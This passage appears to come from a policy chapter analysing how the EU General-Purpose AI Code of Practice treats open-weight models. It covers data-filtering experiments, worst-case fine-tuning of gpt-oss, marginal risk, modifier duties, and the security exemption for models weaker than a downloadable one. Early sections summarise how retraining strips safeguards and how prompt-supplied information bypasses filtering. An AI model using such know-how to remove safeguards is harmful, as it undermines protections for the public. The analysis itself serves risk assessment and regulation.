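Measure 5.1 is only as demanding as the available techniques allow, and the best evidence on them so far is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

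The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had seldom withstood more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and an open-weight provider cannot control which tools people attach.

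The models were also much smaller than those the chapter covers, and biology may be an easy case for filtering. A developer can leave out specialist texts on pathogens without making the model much less useful in general. The skills needed for a cyberattack overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so filtering would probably help the company in the example much less.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how capable the model could become if retrained for harmful purposes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues assumed that others would attempt this, so they retrained the model themselves to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its own "High" risk level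 in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it was perhaps slightly more capable in biology but not a great advance.

This is close to what Measures 4.1 and 5.1 imply for open weights, which is that providers should assess the model as if its removable safeguards were gone. It is also expensive, and the result depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Because o3 outscored expert virologists on practical laboratory questions, performing worse than o3 is less reassuring than it sounds.

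### Absolute or added risk

There is little public record of what safety groups wanted. The AI Office promised to keep responses to its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) confidential, so outsiders can see only what organisations chose to publish and what the chairs reported. The clearest published demand about release is still the Centre for Future Generations' call for credible evidence of mitigation before it.

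The chairs' summaries do not name anyone, but they show pressure in the same direction. After the first draft, some respondents insisted on mandatory outside testing before deployment, with stricter requirements than the chairs had proposed. Others wanted it to be voluntary. For an open model, testing before deployment is the last testing that can still stop the release. Stakeholders also objected that the second draft let companies concentrate on easily identified incidents and required them to keep incident records for only twelve months. The chairs removed the first provision and extended the retention period to 36 months, then to at least five years in the final text. The longer period is particularly useful for open weights because misuse may come to light long after release.

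Open-source advocates reply that publishing weights also improves safety, because anyone can examine the model and report problems. The chairs accepted part of this argument. All three drafts acknowledge that open-source models have a positive impact on AI safety, and the monitoring methods in the final list rely heavily on outside researchers. Hugging Face complained that the third draft weakened transparency overall, harming smaller actors. The second draft had required every signatory to publish its safety framework and its Model Reports or similar documents. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which could make outside scrutiny less effective by leaving researchers unaware of what the developer tested.

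The more difficult argument is over what to compare a model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They found that research on most kinds of misuse was too weak to establish this marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, but not of the groups that wrote the safety chapter.

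Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one release changes, since withholding a model prevents little if equally capable weights are already online. But marginal risk is a poor rule for a series of releases, because small increases in danger from one model to the next can add up to a large one. The final text of the Code uses comparison with other models mainly to decide how much assessment a model needs. The decision to release depends on whether the risk itself is acceptable. Signatories write their own criteria, so they can include marginal risk, but they would have to explain why that makes the overall risk acceptable.

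### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the original developer can do so little about altered copies, responsibility could instead fall on the people who alter them. The chairs left this to the AI Office, saying in the third draft that duties should apply to modifiers "only in clearly specified cases". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a high threshold. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the modification should use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure can use a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

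For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, a modifier would need more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations to meet the criterion. Retraining that model on 300 million tokens, the amount in the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 7.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion when it published the guidelines.

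This protects the many small companies that adapt open models to their own language or industry, which could not carry out the assessments in the chapter. It also means that someone who removes a model's safeguards will almost never become its provider under the compute criterion. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it and treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as a significant change in systemic risk. Criminal law still applies to the person who misuses the model, and companies that build products on it have separate duties under the AI Act. The systemic-risk duties stay with the original developer, which is another reason its assessment before release has to cover what others might do to the model.

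A company whose changes to a model cross the threshold should be responsible only for those changes, but it still needs to know how risky the original model was. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the original developer has to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the modifier may have to repeat some of the original developer's tests.

The guidelines also cover models whose developers clearly exclude the EU from distribution and use. If another company builds such a model into a system and places that system on the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then take on the provider's duties for a model it did not train, with whatever information the developer has chosen to publish.

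## Exemptions that depend on published weights

Publishing a model's weights makes much of the Safety and Security chapter harder to satisfy, but it ends a signatory's duty under Commitment 6 to protect that model and its physical infrastructure against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Securely deleting the weights ends the duty too. The commitment also exempts a closed model if a more capable one is available for download. Appendix 2 separately eases requirements for models that are no riskier than one already accepted, and published weights can help a company qualify.

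### Security until publication

While the security duty applies, a signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These include insiders and outside groups. Samwald and colleagues define an outside group as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, registering every device that holds a copy, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolating the model so that it cannot copy itself out. A signatory can use alternatives if they achieve the same objectives.

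Sub-Measure 12.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that security mitigations "need not apply" to models with openly released weights. Guarding a file that anyone can download would be pointless, but the mitigations did apply during development, until the company had assessed the risks well enough to justify a release. An open-weight developer's main reason to guard a model is that the weights could leak before it finishes the tests that might change or stop the release.

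The later drafts kept this rule but moved the end point. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the duty to guard the weights ran from before training until deletion or open release. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it ended with deletion or "a decision to release". A company that decided in March to publish in May could have stopped guarding the weights in March, even though a late test might still have led it to reverse the decision. The final text makes publication itself the end point again.

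Both drafts also covered unreleased "associated assets", such as algorithmic insights. The final commitment mentions only models and their physical infrastructure, so it does not expressly require developers who publish a model's weights to protect the training methods they keep secret.

### The exemption for weaker models

The chairs added the exemption for weaker models only in the final text, in one sentence. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are publicly available for download. The closest provision in the third draft, which the chairs added after feedback about proportionality, allowed priority for models that posed greater risks. The chairs explained their changes in notes to the second and third drafts, but the final text has no such notes and does not record who asked for the exemption.

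The sentence doesn't specify which capabilities count, how to measure them or how large the difference must be, although a model that only equals the downloadable one is presumably not inferior to it. The downloadable model need not be safe, and its provider need not have signed the Code or assessed the model. A signatory that relies on Appendix 2 must justify this in its Model Report, but the chapter doesn't require the same for Commitment 6. The company should still be able to explain why it relied on the exemption, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

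The glossary may narrow the exemption because it defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Read literally, this means the downloadable model must also have systemic risk. A strong open-weight model below the 10^25 compute threshold would then count only if it had systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, including weaker ones. The chairs can defend it as a judgement about what protection is adequate when a thief would gain little. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so a signatory that dropped all protection would be taking a legal risk.

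### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 resulted from a dispute about outside testing. After the first draft, providers objected that there were too few established evaluators, that mandatory testing could become an approval regime in practice, and that some testing would be unnecessary. The second draft therefore waived outside assessment for providers that had enough in-house expertise and could show that their model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market.

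The third draft set stricter conditions for the comparison. It also let companies reuse earlier analysis for "safely derived models", such as compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model that had already passed. The chairs warned that defining similar models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work on derived models. The final text has a single test and no longer requires the new model to derive from the old one.

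A company first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety mitigations.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

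The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

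The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk and must leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

| Duty | What a similarly safe or safer model is spared | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access after release (Measure 3.5) | Free access for independent evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Risk by risk |
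| External evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Testing by independent outsiders | Risk by risk |
| Model Report updates (Measure 7.6) | The regular six-monthly update | Only if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summaries (Measure 10.2) | Publishing a summary of the Model Report | The model; the company's safety framework is spared only if all its models qualify |

The company must still test the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, write a Model Report, and update the report if its reasoning no longer holds. Appendix 3.5 also lets a signatory go ahead without outside evaluators, regardless of similarity, if it has searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 working days) and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

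Published weights matter most for the visibility condition. The third draft assumed sufficient visibility for "fully open-source models". The final text assumes it for a company's own models, and for other models only if the company has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the parameters. With another provider's weights, a company can run its own tests, study the architecture and try retraining the model. But the weights don't come with a description of the training data or the original developer's records of incidents. The company may still argue that it knows enough if it uses a wider safety margin. Complete visibility alone would not make the model a safe reference, because the other two conditions would still apply.

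The easiest reference model to use is therefore one of the company's own, which favours established developers that already have accepted models. Such a reference is less useful to a company that wants to publish weights. For example, a company may have already assessed a model behind an API and now want to release the same model for download. The benchmark scores are identical, but downloaders could remove the safeguards, so the API version would be a good reference only if its risks were acceptable without them.

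Appendix 2 could also allow standards to loosen gradually. A model that qualifies as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one once it has completed the rest of the process. If each generation scores slightly higher than the last, several minor increases could add up to a material one without any outside evaluation. The safety margin and the rule against material increases should limit this, but the company applies both itself.

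### A worked comparison

Suppose a laboratory that has not signed the Code published a large open-weight model with systemic risk in spring 2026, without assessing it under the Code. A signatory is now preparing two closed models, A and B. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Test | Open model | Closed model A | Closed model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 78 | 71 | 74 |
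| Coding | 70 | 64 | 76 |
| Cyberattack tasks | 55 | 48 | 61 |
| Biology | 62 | 57 | 49 |
| Average | 66.25 | 60 | 65 |

Model A is weaker than the open model on every test. If the tests capture its abilities well, it is exempt from Commitment 6, so the signatory need not set a Security Goal for it or follow Appendix 4. The exemption applies even though nobody has assessed the open model under the Code.

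Under Appendix 2, however, the same open model cannot serve as a reference model because it came out after July 2025 and the AI Office has no Model Report for it. The signatory must still have outsiders evaluate model A before release, unless it has another reference model or cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Model B is harder to classify because it is better than the open model at coding and cyberattacks but worse at biology. If the open model met all the conditions for a safe reference under Appendix 2, Model B might qualify as similarly safe for biological risk but not for cyber offence. Outsiders would then still have to test its cyber abilities, and the six-monthly updates would continue.

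Commitment 6 does not distinguish between risks. Model B has a slightly lower average than the open model, so a company that compared averages could stop protecting it even though it is better at attacks. Applying the duty separately to each risk wouldn't work either, because anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities. The most sensible reading is that, to be exempt, a model must be weaker than the open model in every capability that matters for a systemic risk. This reading fits the chapter's aim of reducing those risks and would keep model B protected.

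This reading can also be stricter than the exemption's purpose requires. A second open model might score 80 in coding and 66 on cyberattack tasks, but only 40 in biology. On each test, at least one of the two open models would then outscore model B. The exemption still wouldn't apply, because it requires one superior model, and under the glossary such comparisons refer to a single version.

Uneven profiles like these are likely in practice. A careful open-weight developer might filter dangerous biology out of its training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and publish a model that is excellent at everything else. If the exemption depended on average capability, that release could end the duty to protect a closed model that still had the dangerous knowledge.

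### How many models the exemption could reach

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The exemption doesn't depend on where a model comes from, so a Chinese release counts as much as a European one.

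The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026. If a closed model has to be weaker in every relevant capability, the widest gap determines how long the duty lasts. A leading closed model released in early December 2026 might fall behind an open one in general ability by March 2027, but not in cyber offence until June or July. Commitment 6 does not limit the exemption to new models, so the duty would presumably end then, even if the closed model were still on sale.

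This suggests that the exemption could cover a large share of closed models with systemic risk, including many that are more than about seven months old and newer ones built to be cheap rather than powerful. It would not cover the few leading models or stronger ones not yet released. These estimates are rough because neither gap measures ability in biology or manipulation, and a closed model with an unusual strength could stay ahead for much longer.

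Appendix 2 would cover far fewer models on the basis of other companies' weights. Moonshot AI, for example, has not signed the Code. Its latest open-weight models could exempt competitors from the security duty, but they could serve as safe reference models only if Moonshot had completed the chapter's process despite not signing. Open-weight models from before July 2025 need no Model Report to qualify, but new models with systemic risk will seldom score as low as they do.

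### Is the exemption justified?

The case for the exemption is that guarding a model achieves little when criminals can download a better one. Strong security costs money and slows research, and a company with limited staff could make better use of them protecting a model that has no public equal. Most companies will protect their closed weights anyway to keep them from competitors. This is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over releasing weights. It is more convincing here because stealing a weaker model mostly gives the thief something worse than what is already free, whereas an open release can add to what the public has.

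The main objection is that each stronger open release lowers the security duty for everyone else, even if the release was irresponsible. A developer outside the Code can therefore help set how much security signatories owe. The effect is also close to permanent, since nobody can recall copies of the weights. This matters more for a company's next model than for the one that has fallen behind. The chairs noted in the third draft that some mitigations, particularly for security, can take up to a year to put in place. A company that relied on the exemption for its current models might have too little protection ready when its next model overtook the best open-weight model, possibly in the middle of training.

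The argument about theft supports dropping only the measures that keep weights secret, but Commitment 6 also exempts a weaker model from Appendix 4's measures against sabotage, including checks for tampering with training data. An intruder who secretly altered a closed model could harm everyone who uses it, even if a better model were available to download.
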